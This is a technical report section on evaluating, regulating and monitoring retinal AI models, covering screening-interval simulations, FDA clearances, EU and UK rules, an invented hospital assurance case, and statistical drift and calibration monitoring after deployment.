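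The developers of DeepDR Plus simulated what would happen if screening intervals followed its forecasts, without changing anyone's appointments. They applied the model to baseline photographs of 2,185 Chinese adults with diabetes and no or mild DR, who then had annual examinations for five years. They compared the interval the model would have recommended for each person with the date on which that person's disease actually progressed.

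The average recommended interval was 31.97 months instead of 12, which the developers describe as a 62% reduction in screening frequency. That figure is too high because it comes from dividing 12 by the average interval, and people with short intervals account for most of the appointments, as the table shows.

| Recommended interval | Share of participants | Screenings a year per 100 participants |
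|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30.6% | 30.6 |
| 2 years | 20.0% | 10.0 |
| 3 years | 19.6% | 6.5 |
| 4 years | 11.9% | 3.0 |
| 5 years | 17.9% | 3.6 |
| All | 100% | 53.7 |

Annual screening would require 100 screenings a year for the same people. If everyone kept to the same interval, the number of screenings would still fall by about 46%.

The developers estimate that detection of progression to vision-threatening DR would have been late in four of 2,185 participants (0.18%). The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.07% to 0.47%, or 700 to 4,700 late diagnoses in a programme for a million similar people. These percentages are of all participants, including those who never progressed. If, for example, 40 people had developed vision-threatening DR, four late diagnoses would be 10% of them. Detection of any progression would have been late in 23 participants (1.05%).

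The estimate could be too favourable because it excludes the people who did not complete the five years, about 8% of those enrolled, and because the developers left out ungradable photographs. A clinic would need a default interval for patients whose eyes it cannot photograph clearly, many of whom would be older people with cataract.

The developers also estimate that using the photograph model instead of the clinical one to decide who receives intensive diabetes care could prevent 47% of progression (95% confidence interval 12% to 95%). The model had no part in deciding which participants entered the intensive care programme, so the estimate depends on statistical adjustment to make them comparable with those outside it. The paper's heading that the system "improves clinical outcomes" is therefore premature.

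*Safety and cost-effectiveness of individualised screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Broadbent et al., 2021) reports a randomised trial in Liverpool that assigned 4,534 people either to annual screening or to an interval of 6, 12 or 24 months based on their risk. A calculator estimated this risk from clinical measurements and previous retinopathy grades, without an image model. Attendance at the first follow-up was 83.6% with individual intervals and 84.7% with annual screening. Screening found sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy in 1.4% of participants with individual intervals and 1.7% of those screened annually, a difference within the margin the researchers had set in advance. The individual intervals required 43% fewer appointments.

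The Liverpool trial supports risk-based intervals, but only up to two years. DeepDR Plus would assign about half of its participants intervals of three years or more. Attendance might fall when people wait that long, and their blood sugar or treatment could change in ways that a model cannot predict from a single photograph. The trial also provides a benchmark for image models, since a clinical calculator achieved nearly the same saving as the corrected estimate for DeepDR Plus, though in a different population.

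A trial of an image-based model could randomise patients to screening intervals set by the model or by a clinical calculator. Everyone would need an examination on the same final date. Otherwise, the group with longer intervals could appear healthier only because nobody had yet checked for disease. The main outcomes would be the amount of sight-threatening disease found late, any loss of vision and the number of appointments. The DeepDR Plus paper describes randomised trials as future work, and it is unclear whether anyone has completed one for any image-based progression model.

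## What regulators require and how to argue that a model is safe to use

Regulators mainly require evidence that retinal software is accurate and that its developer controls the known risks. The software can reach the market without a trial showing that it prevents vision loss. A hospital then has to decide whether the developer's evidence applies to its own patients, cameras and appointment system.

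### The American rules for retinal software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides medical devices into three classes by risk, and retinal diagnostic software is in class II, the middle one. The category for this software dates from 2018, when the developer of IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, used the route for devices with no equivalent on the market (FDA, *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*). Later products can take a shorter route called 510(k), in which the company shows substantial equivalence to a product already on sale, known as the predicate.

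21 CFR 886.1100 lists special controls that every product in this category must meet. The table compares some of these controls, as they stood in the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations) in August 2026, with the problems that earlier tests revealed.

| Special control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Describe how camera hardware affects performance, and set minimum specifications | How many camera models to test |
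| Measure how results vary with the user and the camera | How much variation is acceptable |
| Report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals | The minimum values, and calibration |
| Justify any assumption that several samples from one patient are independent | Leakage between training and test data |
| Test under the expected conditions of use | Which subgroups to report separately |

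The developer must also train users to take good photographs, and the label must describe the patients and clinics in the clinical test. The special controls do not specifically require a test for shortcuts. The software documentation must be based on a comprehensive hazard analysis, which could include shortcuts, but only if the developer or a reviewer thinks of them.

### iPredict-DR and its one camera

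On 2 July 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared iPredict-DR to detect more than mild DR in adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of DR. The clearance covers only photographs from the iCare DRSPlus camera, whereas its predicate, IDx-DR, uses the Topcon NW400. The company's summary calls the two products equivalent partly because both use two 45-degree photographs of each eye, but that does not make the cameras interchangeable. The company tested iPredict-DR on DRSPlus photographs, so its accuracy on NW400 photographs is unknown.

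A clearance names a camera because the evidence comes from that camera. In São Paulo, switching from a Canon to a Nikon camera made some outputs worse but not others, so a developer can't infer that a model will work with a camera from the camera's specifications alone.

The iPredict-DR trial analysed 871 people, of whom 215 had more than mild DR by the reference standard. The software flagged 184 of these 215, a sensitivity of 85.6% (95% confidence interval 80.3% to 89.7%). It also flagged 54 of the other 656, so its specificity was 91.8%. If graders could not grade a person's reference images, the analysis generally counted that person as having the disease. This rule may have lowered the measured sensitivity, because a negative result from the software for such a person counted as an error.

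According to the summary, the software produced a usable result for 863 of 871 people, or 99.1%. But 886 people completed the study, and the analysis excluded cases where both the reference images and the software's result were ungradable. If that accounts for all 15 people left out, the software produced a usable result for 97.4% of those who completed the study.

In the trial, 25% of participants had the disease, as did 77% of those the software flagged. In a clinic where only 5% of patients have the disease, about 35% of those flagged would have it, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

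To measure variation, three operators photographed 50 people repeatedly with two units of the same camera model. All three operators' photographs gave the same result for 91% of eyes, above the company's target of 80%. This is useful evidence about operators and individual cameras, but not about other camera models. The summary reports the participants' age, sex and race but not the accuracy for each group.

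### Changing a model after clearance

Adding a camera or retraining the network can require a new 510(k). The special controls include a protocol that describes which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's quality rules require the manufacturer to review and document changes even when they need no new submission.

A predetermined change control plan goes further by letting a developer obtain permission for specified changes in advance. Congress created this option in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on it for AI devices two years later. The plan describes the changes, explains how the developer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A plan for an AMD progression model might propose adding one named camera. The developer would photograph the same patients with the old and new cameras, compare the forecasts,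 and release the update only if sensitivity and calibration met limits that the FDA had already accepted.

Such a plan can't authorise every later change. A developer could not use a plan for a new camera to make the model forecast a different disease, and a plan only to retrain the model on new data would give the FDA little to assess. The public summary for iPredict-DR mentions no such plan. The device's indications name the camera, so a second camera would probably need another submission.

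The FDA also published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices from design to monitoring after sale. It is separate from the guidance on change plans. FDA guidance is not binding even in final form, but developers should check the current status of this draft before preparing a submission.

### Forecasts and the FDA

As of late November 2026, the FDA is not known to have cleared any model to forecast the progression of retinal disease. iPredict-DR is listed in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database under "Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device". It detects existing disease, as do the other products in that group, IDx-DR, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. The company behind iPredict-DR is seeking clearance for early detection of AMD, according to Fierce Biotech, but this also differs from forecasting the disease. Later clearances should appear in the FDA's periodically updated public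 list, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices*.

Some cleared products come close to forecasting. Innolitics' *21 CFR 886.1600* describes a home OCT system that shows where the retina may contain fluid, so that a doctor can monitor it between visits. Carl Zeiss Meditec's *ZEISS CLINIC 360 receives FDA 510k clearance* (2026) announces software that shows trends in a glaucoma patient's measurements and alerts the clinician to changes. Neither description includes an estimate of a patient's future risk.

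One model reportedly cleared in November 2026 uses retinal images to estimate the future risk of cardiovascular disease, not eye disease. Its South Korean maker, Mediwhale (2026), announced the 510(k) clearance. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease*, identifies the product as Dr Noon CVD and its output as the ten-year risk of disease caused by narrowed arteries. Because these sources are a company announcement and a secondary report, a buyer should confirm the clearance and its exact indications in the FDA's database.

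The FDA's summary should also show which cameras the clearance covers and how the company defined the outcome. Agreement with a conventional risk score would be weaker evidence than correct forecasts of heart attacks and strokes. According to MedPath's *Mediwhale Pursues FDA Approval for AI Retinal Scan to Detect Cardiovascular Risk*, the FDA required data from Hispanic patients before a possible approval. If so, the agency was checking for a population shift between the model's earlier data and American patients.

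RTTNews' *FDA Clears AI Tool That Predicts Breast Cancer Risk Years Before Diagnosis* (2026) reports the clearance of Mammo Risk, which uses a mammogram to estimate cancer risk over three, four or five years. The supporting evidence came from an independent US study of more than 65,000 mammograms from ten sites. The FDA can therefore clear a forecast made from an image, so the absence of a cleared retinal progression model is more likely due to a lack of evidence or applications than to a legal bar.

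However, the existing retinal category may not fit such a model. It covers software for "diagnostic screening to identify retinal diseases or conditions", and its required measures include neither calibration nor a time horizon. The developer would have to find a suitable predicate in another category or ask the FDA to create a new category, which could set requirements for censoring, minimum follow-up and the accuracy of absolute risks.

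### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation lists prediction and prognosis among the purposes that make software a medical device. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a resulting decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Delayed treatment of wet AMD can permanently destroy central vision, so a regulator could argue for a high class if a model's forecast set the date of the next examination.

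Under the EU's medical device regulation, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess any product in class IIa or higher before the manufacturer can apply a CE mark, which allows sale across the EU. If a device is used with other equipment, the regulation also requires the combination to be safe and the instructions to state any restrictions. For retinal software, these can include limits on which cameras may be used.

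The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including medical AI that needs a notified body's assessment. Developers must manage risks, examine their data for bias, and use data that represent the people and setting the system is intended for. They must also design the system to withstand errors and, where appropriate, adversarial examples. The Act distinguishes changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment from unplanned ones, much as the FDA does with its change plans.

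These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the postponed dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed changes to the device rules that would alter how the AI Act applies to them. A developer planning a launch in 2028 should watch for changes to both laws. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

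In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software. Great Britain accepts its own UKCA mark and, under transitional rules, the CE mark. Its device regulations derive from older EU directives, which put much software in the lowest risk class and let manufacturers assess it themselves. The MHRA has said it intends to move more software into higher risk classes. Stronger duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in June 2025. Later that year, a national commission began work on recommendations for regulating AI in health care.

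A CE or UKCA mark doesn't show that a model suits a particular clinic. Toku's CLAiR, another system that estimates cardiovascular risk from retinal images, received both marks in early 2024, according to OT's *Toku gains CE and UKCA marks for retinal image analysis technology* (2024). A hospital considering CLAiR would still need to know how it performs on local patients and cameras.

The National Health Service (NHS) has further requirements. England's diabetic eye screening programme specifies which cameras staff may use and how they take photographs, and the UK National Screening Committee advises on major changes to screening. The UK has no national screening programme for AMD, so a hospital using an AMD forecast would follow the NHS's general rules for digital products. Two NHS clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy the software,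 require a record of hazards and a written safety case.

### What reporting and appraisal tools cover

Journals and reviewers use separate checklists to judge whether a study has reported enough and whether its methods could bias the result. Meeting these checklists does not authorise a developer to sell a product, but the items can help a hospital decide what to request from the developer.

| Tool | Type of study | Relevant items |
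|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development or testing of a prediction model | Differences between development and test data, calibration, fairness, subgroup results |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Appraisal of prediction-model studies | Bias and applicability in participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | Source of the data, reference standard, performance and fairness |
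| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | Software version, poor-quality inputs, human use and analysis of errors |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use in live clinics | User behaviour, errors, safety and changes to the system |

TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI fit a progression model best. STARD-AI suits tests that detect a condition already present. Image-based models still need a randomised trial of screening intervals. CONSORT-AI would apply to that trial, and DECIDE-AI to a small pilot before it.

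These tools can expose a distribution shift if the authors report the data fully. For example, a table of patients' ages and cameras in the development and test sets may show that neither set includes the kind of patient a hospital treats. But none of the five requires an experiment to test whether a model uses a shortcut. A developer can report accuracy by camera without masking the image, comparing patients of the same disease grade, or making the image look as if another camera took it while keeping the eye the same.

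Stating that a dataset came from several sources also helps only if the reader notices the danger. In the pooled dataset where image width almost perfectly identified DR, a complete list of sources would have been a warning, but only a further check revealed how strong the association was. The error analysis in CONSORT-AI could help researchers find a shortcut, but not if the shortcut worked throughout the trial.

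Studies also omit basic information. Chen and colleagues found that 15 of 37 prospective studies of eye AI neither stated nor implied who should use the model. The studies described how people labelled the training images for only 18 of the 27 models. The review covers papers up to January 2022, before most of these tools existed, so reporting may have improved.

### An assurance case for one hospital

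An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim specific enough that evidence could disprove it. The following case and its numbers are invented.

A hospital examines 1,000 patients with intermediate AMD every six months. It wants to use a model that estimates, from a fundus photograph, a patient's risk of developing wet AMD within a year. Patients above a fixed risk threshold would return every three months and the others once a year. The claim is that, for these patients, version 1.0 of the model can set the intervals without lengthening the average wait for a diagnosis of wet AMD or increasing the total number of visits.

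The two main hazards are missed progression and needless visits. If the model gives a low score to someone who is about to develop wet AMD, that person may wait up to a year for the next examination. If it gives high scores to too many stable patients, they make unnecessary journeys and fill appointments that other people need.

To test the claim, the hospital runs the model on stored photographs of 1,000 past patients. Eighty of these patients developed wet AMD within a year. The model flags 68 of the 80 and 230 of the other 920. If disease begins at a random time between visits, the average wait for a diagnosis is half the interval.

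| | Everyone every six months | Intervals set by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a year | 2,000 | 1,894 |
| Average wait among the 80 who progress | 3 months | 2.2 months |
| Progressors with a 12-month interval | 0 | 12 |

The claim holds in this calculation, but the overall average doesn't show that the 12 missed patients would wait six months on average instead of three. The hospital therefore also has to decide whether faster diagnosis for 68 people justifies slower diagnosis for 12, which can't be determined from the model's accuracy alone.

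The calculation shows which results would make the claim fail. If the model's sensitivity is *s*, the average wait in months is:

Average wait = 1.5*s* + 6(1 − *s*)

This exceeds three months when sensitivity is below two-thirds. Visits exceed 2,000 when the model flags more than a third of patients. With 68 of 80 progressors flagged, sensitivity is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 91%, entirely above the two-thirds limit.

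The hospital then separates the results by camera.

| Camera | Patients | Progressors flagged | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Stable patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 750 | 56 of 60 | 93% (84–97%) | 184 of 690 |
| B | 250 | 12 of 20 | 60% (39–78%) | 46 of 230 |

On camera B, the estimated sensitivity is below two-thirds, so the claim fails for a quarter of the patients even though the combined result passed. The model flags fewer people in both groups on camera B, which could mean its scores are simply lower there. A separate threshold for camera B might help, but the hospital would need to test it on other patients.

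For now, the hospital permits the model only on camera A and keeps camera B patients on six-month intervals. By the same calculation, there would be 1,970 total visits and the average wait would be 2.1 months. The number of progressors moved to annual visits would fall from 12 to 4. Because the hospital chose this restriction after seeing the results, it should confirm the figures on new patients.

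Sensitivity by camera is only part of the argument that a model is safe to use. The argument also needs other evidence, any piece of which could refute the safety claim or remove the reason to use the model.

| Statement to support | Evidence | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model responds to the eye, not the clinic | Masking tests and comparisons within the same grade, age and camera | Ranking near chance within those groups |
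| The photograph adds useful information | Comparison with a rule based on age and AMD severity | The simpler rule gives equally short waits |
| Predicted risks are accurate | Local calibration for each age band | Observed cases far above predicted cases in any band |
| Patients without usable photographs are safe | Count of failures and their next appointments | Failed photographs lead to annual visits |
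| The clinic can follow the schedule | Pilot with real appointments | Flagged patients cannot return within three months |

Some gaps would remain even with good results. Eighty cases are far fewer than the recommended minimum of 200. The past patients had visits every six months, so the study does not show whether people would attend after a year. New treatments could change the risk. The hospital may have too few patients from some ethnic groups to measure sensitivity for them. If so, it should state this in the safety case instead of assuming that the overall figure applies.

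The evidence supports the model only under certain conditions of use:

- Staff use version 1.0 with camera A, and only for patients with intermediate AMD who have never had wet AMD in either eye.
- Patients without a usable photograph keep their six-month appointments.
- Doctors may shorten an interval that the model recommends, but not lengthen it.
- Patients know to contact the clinic at once if their central vision blurs or distorts.
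- The hospital suspends the model after a change of camera, software or treatment until someone has reviewed the case.

The safety case should name the person who can suspend the model. Otherwise, staff may notice a failure but have no authority to return everyone to six-month visits.

### Premarket testing or local validation

Some of these tests are much easier for a developer or regulator than for a hospital. The developer has the training records needed to look for leakage and hidden links between cameras and outcomes. Chen and colleagues describe a commercial tool for predicting health needs that used past medical spending as a proxy for need, and selected Black patients for extra services less often than equally ill White patients. Because the training data were proprietary, researchers had to reverse-engineer the tool to find the cause.

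Stricter premarket rules could require shortcut tests, calibration and results from several cameras. Companies do not always volunteer for independent comparisons, and results are available for only a minority of those that Rudnicka and colleagues invited. Compulsory tests would also spare hundreds of hospitals from repeating the same work, and could reveal faults before they delay patients' diagnoses.

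The main objection to more testing is that it takes time and money, and may keep useful software from clinics with few specialists. The iPredict-DR trial enrolled 922 people to support use with one camera, and the FDA cleared the software just over seven months after receiving the application. Repeating a full trial for every camera would be expensive. A cheaper requirement would be to photograph each patient in a smaller group with several camera models, extending the 50-person study of operators.

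Even a large premarket trial cannot reproduce every clinic's conditions. With local validation, a hospital can test the model with the exact combination of patients, cameras, staff and thresholds it will use, then monitor the model as these change. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* (Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara, 2026) concludes that DR screening is closest to being ready for clinical use, but that use across different devices is still at the research stage. The review did not formally assess each study's risk of bias, but its conclusion agrees with the mixed results from Canon and Nikon cameras.

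Local validation works better for detection than for forecasting. A hospital can photograph patients, have specialists grade the images, and learn within weeks whether a detection model works. For a one-year forecast, it has to wait a year or find old photographs with known outcomes. A smaller hospital with 250 patients like those in the invented case would see about 20 progress within a year. If the model flagged 17 of them, sensitivity would again be 85%, but the confidence interval would run from 64% to 95%. The hospital could not rule out a sensitivity below two-thirds, where the model would make the average wait longer.

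The case for stricter premarket testing is therefore stronger for progression models than for detection models. Developers should have to show the effects of age, disease severity and camera in a study that includes enough patients whose disease progressed to measure those effects. Hospitals would still check image quality, the share of patients flagged and performance on their own camera, and could pool their outcomes with other hospitals that use the same version of the model. A small hospital that had to establish a forecast's safety on its own would often have to either wait several years or rely on about 20 cases.

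## Monitoring a model after deployment

A hospital that starts using a two-year forecast in January can't fully check that month's forecasts until two years later. If a new camera makes the forecasts unreliable in March, the hospital could give patients the wrong appointment dates for two years before their outcomes show the fault.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) divides monitoring into detecting changes in the data and detecting changes in the model's performance. Detecting changes in performance requires true outcomes, which are often late, costly or missing. For a model that predicts progression, they are always late, so at first a hospital has to rely mainly on changes in the data.

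### What a clinic can check now and what it must wait for

| Measure | When the clinic knows it | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, software version, image size | At once | New equipment or an unannounced update |
| Share of ungradable images | Within weeks | A faulty camera, new staff or older patients |
| Patients' ages and baseline grades | Within weeks | Different patients are attending |
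| Spread of predicted risks, share flagged | Within weeks | Different images, patients or processing |
| Specialists' grades for a sample of photographs | Within months | The model misreads current disease |
| Calibration, ranking, missed progression | After the forecast period | The forecasts are wrong |

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes hospital software that records the input, output, time and model version for every prediction, and how the clinician used that prediction. With such a log, most of the early checks need little extra work.

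Each clinic needs its own monitoring figures because pooled figures can hide a change at one site. If the share of ungradable images doubles from 10% to 20% at one of ten equally busy clinics, the combined share rises only from 10% to 11%. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a separate monitor at each site for this reason.

Sampling and regrading photographs can show whether a model still recognises existing disease. Brant and colleagues did this for Google's system in India, with 4,537 photographs, or about 250 per quarter. On average, only about eight of those showed severe or proliferative DR. If the system's sensitivity had fallen to 80%, it would still have had a 17% chance of catching all eight. The share of ungradable photographs is much more informative at this sample size. It averaged 20.9%, and chance alone would give it a standard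 deviation of about 2.6 percentage points between quarters, so a rise to 30% would have stood out within one quarter. The main results pool all the quarters, so they do not show whether accuracy changed over time.

*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* compares a live screening service before and after it introduced a detection tool. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, this Spanish study covered more than 42,000 patients, and the tool raised general practitioners' sensitivity while specificity stayed high. A single before-and-after comparison measures the effect of introducing a tool, but detecting a later decline in performance requires repeated measurements.

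### Testing whether new images differ from old ones

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated monitoring for distribution shift in a model that grades diabetic retinopathy (DR). They used 130,486 EyePACS photographs from 31,805 patients. To simulate a shift, they drew one sample from the original photographs and another from only one group, such as women or patients with other eye diseases. They then compared the samples using three tests, none of which needed disease labels for the new images.

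The first test trains a classifier to tell old images from new ones, then applies it to images that it has not seen:

Difference = average score on old images − average score on new images

The tester shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculates the difference each time to see how large a difference chance could produce. If the difference between the original groups is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones, it counts as a shift.

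The second, a kernel test, uses a network to measure how similar pairs of images are. It signals a shift if images from the same set resemble each other more than images from different sets do.

The third compares the DR model's own outputs on the two sets, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Suppose 70% of old images and 55% of new ones have a predicted risk below 10%, and this gap of 0.15 is the largest. For a single score and *n* images in each set, the gap must exceed about 1.36 × √(2/*n*) to count as a shift. That limit is 0.19 with 100 images and 0.14 with 200, so the test would detect this change only with the larger sample. This test requires no training on new images.

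The classifier performed best overall. The table shows how many images it needed from each of the two sources, and the DR model's sensitivity in the group of patients whose images made up the new set. The DR model's sensitivity across all patients was 0.66.

| New images come only from | Training + test images, per source | Shifts detected | Sensitivity for referable DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs too poor to grade | 100 + 50 | 100% | Not measurable |
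| Patients with other diseases | 500 + 100 | 100% | 0.82 |
| Photographs of barely adequate quality | 500 + 500 | 100% | 0.66 |
| White patients | 100 + 500 | 100% | 0.54 |
| Latin American patients | 2,000 + 500 | Nearly 100% | 0.66 |
| Women | 30,000 + 500 | 79% | 0.66 |

Latin American patients made up 69% of the original data, so a sample containing only them looked much like the original. The other two tests detected neither that shift nor the shift in sex.

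A clinic that photographs 40 patients a week and uses one image from each would need about four weeks to collect 150 new images, 25 weeks to collect 1,000 and more than 14 years to collect 30,500. Real changes may take longer to detect than simulated ones, because a clinic's patients rarely switch entirely to one group. When Koch and colleagues made low-quality photographs more common without excluding the others, weaker shifts were harder to detect. They did not test a change of camera.

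### Harmless shifts and undetected failures

The last column of the table shows little relation between how easily a shift is detected and how much it harms performance. The classifier always detected the change to barely adequate photographs, but the DR model's sensitivity stayed at 0.66 and its specificity fell only from 0.98 to 0.97. The shift toward patients with other diseases raised sensitivity. A shift toward White patients was just as easy to detect, but it would have lowered sensitivity by 12 percentage points. Koch and colleagues built the DR model for demonstration and did not adjust its threshold for clinical use, so another model could respond differently to the same shifts.

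In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch between detected shift and measured performance in 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. A test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, but the model's average AUC across 14 conditions barely changed. That average could still hide a decline for one condition. They suggest using a detected shift to decide when to pay for new labels if labels are expensive or slow to arrive.

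Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, twelve independent monthly checks have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing several clinics or measurements raises that chance further, unless the hospital uses a stricter limit for each test.

Some changes, such as a new treatment, can make the forecasts wrong without changing the baseline images, so comparing old and new photographs cannot reveal them. A fault that affects a small group may also be too rare to alter the overall distribution.

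*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation with mental-health data in which precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor of the inputs reliably detected the fall. An alarm based on true outcomes went off soon after the decline began when outcomes were available immediately, later when they were delayed by a week, and never during the simulation when they were delayed by months or years. The simulated clinic saw 300 patients a day, far more than most eye clinics do.

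### Comparing observed with expected progression

Once outcomes are known, the hospital can compare the number of patients who progressed with the number the model predicted. If 2,000 patients each have a predicted two-year risk of 5%, about 100 should progress, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 9.7. A count of 130 would be about three standard deviations too high. If the predictions were correct, a count that high would occur by chance only about once or twice in a thousand such comparisons.

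When patients have different predicted risks *p*, the same calculation for *O* observed cases is:

*z* = (*O* − Σ*p*) / √Σ*p*(1 − *p*)

The result is available two years after the last of the 2,000 patients is photographed. If photographing them all takes the hospital a year, the result comes three years after the first forecast. The analysis also has to account for patients who left or died, as in the original validation.

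If the model also predicts one-year risk, its predictions can be checked earlier, though the check is weaker. With a one-year risk of 2.5%, 50 of the 2,000 patients should progress within a year. A 30% excess would mean 65 cases, about 2.1 standard deviations above the expected number. A hospital with only 250 patients would expect 12.5 cases in two years, and a 30% excess would be only 1.1 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. This is another reason for small hospitals to pool their outcomes.

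Researchers can also use a control chart, which adds each outcome to a running total and raises an alarm when the total crosses a preset limit. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compare several versions in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. Checking calibration in every subgroup can detect a fault sooner than checking the overall average, but a very small group can set off the alarm. The alarm may also mean the model was poorly calibrated for that group from the start.

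### New treatments and treatment prompted by the model

Trial results for fenofibrate show how much a new treatment can make a model overestimate risk. In *Effect of Fenofibrate on Progression of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Preiss, Logue and colleagues (2024) randomised adults with early diabetic retinopathy or maculopathy from Scotland's screening programme to fenofibrate or a placebo. Oxford Population Health reports a 27% lower risk of progression with the drug, and ConsultantLive gives the rates as 22.7% with fenofibrate and 29.2% with placebo. A model that correctly predicted the average risk in the placebo group would have an observed/expected ratio of 22.7/29.2 = 0.78 in the fenofibrate group.

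Such an effect can hide a fault in the model. Suppose half of the 2,000 patients take a drug that lowers their risk by the same proportion, and a camera problem makes the model predict 100 cases when 130 would have occurred without the drug. About 116 cases now occur, only 1.6 standard deviations above the predicted number. The calibration check no longer gives a clear warning, although the model still underestimates the risk of untreated patients.

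The same problem affects forecasts of geographic atrophy. Mantel, Lasagni Vitar and De Zanet (2025), in *Modeling pegcetacoplan treatment effect for atrophic age-related macular degeneration*, used a model that forecasts how atrophy will spread without pegcetacoplan. In trials, monthly injections of the drug slowed growth by about 20% over two years. If the model correctly forecast 2.5 mm² of growth without treatment, the atrophy in a treated eye with the average response would grow by only 2.0 mm². Mantel and colleagues, two of whom work for the company behind the model, used this difference to illustrate the drug's possible benefit. They did not test the forecasts in treated patients.

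According to *The Biochemical and Genetic Architecture of Geographic Atrophy*, the United States approved pegcetacoplan in February 2023, but the European Medicines Agency did not authorise it. The same model could therefore become miscalibrated in an American clinic but remain accurate in a European one.

A treatment change can also coincide with a change in imaging. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic Atrophy Progression in Clinical Practice Before and After Pegcetacoplan Treatment*, followed 168 eyes at a Texas practice. The area where a layer of supporting cells had disappeared grew by 1.1 mm² a year before treatment and 0.48 mm² a year afterwards. The second figure has a 95% confidence interval of −0.40 to 1.4, so the change is uncertain. The practice also switched from 49-line to 97-line OCT scans in 2023, the year the drug was approved. Scanning some eyes with both settings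 would help to separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the new scans.

A model's forecast can lead clinicians to treat a patient, and if the treatment prevents the disease, the forecast looks wrong. In the invented example below, the model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and treatment halves their risk.

| | Nobody treated | Flagged patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who progress | 60 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
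| Other patients who progress | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Observed/expected cases | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| AUC of the flag | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The model helped prevent 30 cases, yet its calibration and AUC both appear worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a "victim of its own success". Retraining it on these outcomes could do harm because, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains, the new version may underestimate the risk for untreated patients. Here it would estimate a 15% risk for the flagged patients, but their risk would return to 30% if the clinic stopped treating them.

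Decisions based on the model can also make a poor forecast look correct. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts almost certain death, so doctors withhold life support and the patient dies. In an eye clinic, patients with low scores may have fewer examinations, so their disease may go undetected and the low scores may look correct. A fair count of missed cases requires examining a random sample of these patients on a fixed date.

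The hospital can separate the model's accuracy from the effects of treatment only if it records who received which treatment and when. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) proposes checking performance only among patients who received standard care, comparing those with similar characteristics. This works if doctors' choice of treatment among similar patients is unrelated to any remaining differences in risk, but not if, for example, they treat the patients whose eyes look worse in ways nobody recorded.

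Randomising patients to different treatments avoids that assumption, but a hospital can't withhold an effective treatment for wet AMD to test a model. It could run a new model without showing clinicians the forecasts, so the forecasts can't affect care. It would still have to account for other treatments and wait for the outcomes.

### Responding to an alarm

The hospital and developer should agree on triggers and responses before the model goes live. The triggers below are only examples, because the right limits depend on the number of patients and the harm a wrong forecast could cause.

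| Response | Possible trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | A clinic's ungradable share is three standard deviations above normal, or two successive samples show a shift | Hospital quality team, with the developer |
| Restrict to known cameras | An untested camera appears, or regrading finds more errors on one camera | The hospital's named clinical lead |
| Recalibrate | Observed cases are three standard deviations from expected, ranking is unchanged and treatment does not explain the gap | Developer, with the hospital's agreement |
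| Retrain | Ranking has worsened among patients of similar grade and age | Developer |
| Withdraw | Patients are at risk of serious harm and no safe restriction is available | Clinical lead locally; manufacturer or regulator across the market |

An investigation should start with software updates, image processing and system errors, which are quick to check. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) gives an example from Clalit Health Services, which used a model to forecast hospital admissions. Monitoring found a shift in the recorded values of a blood test. Clalit then ran the model on past data with and without a correction for the shift, to measure how much the shift affected the predictions. An eye clinic could similarly process the same photographs with its old and new software and compare the forecasts.

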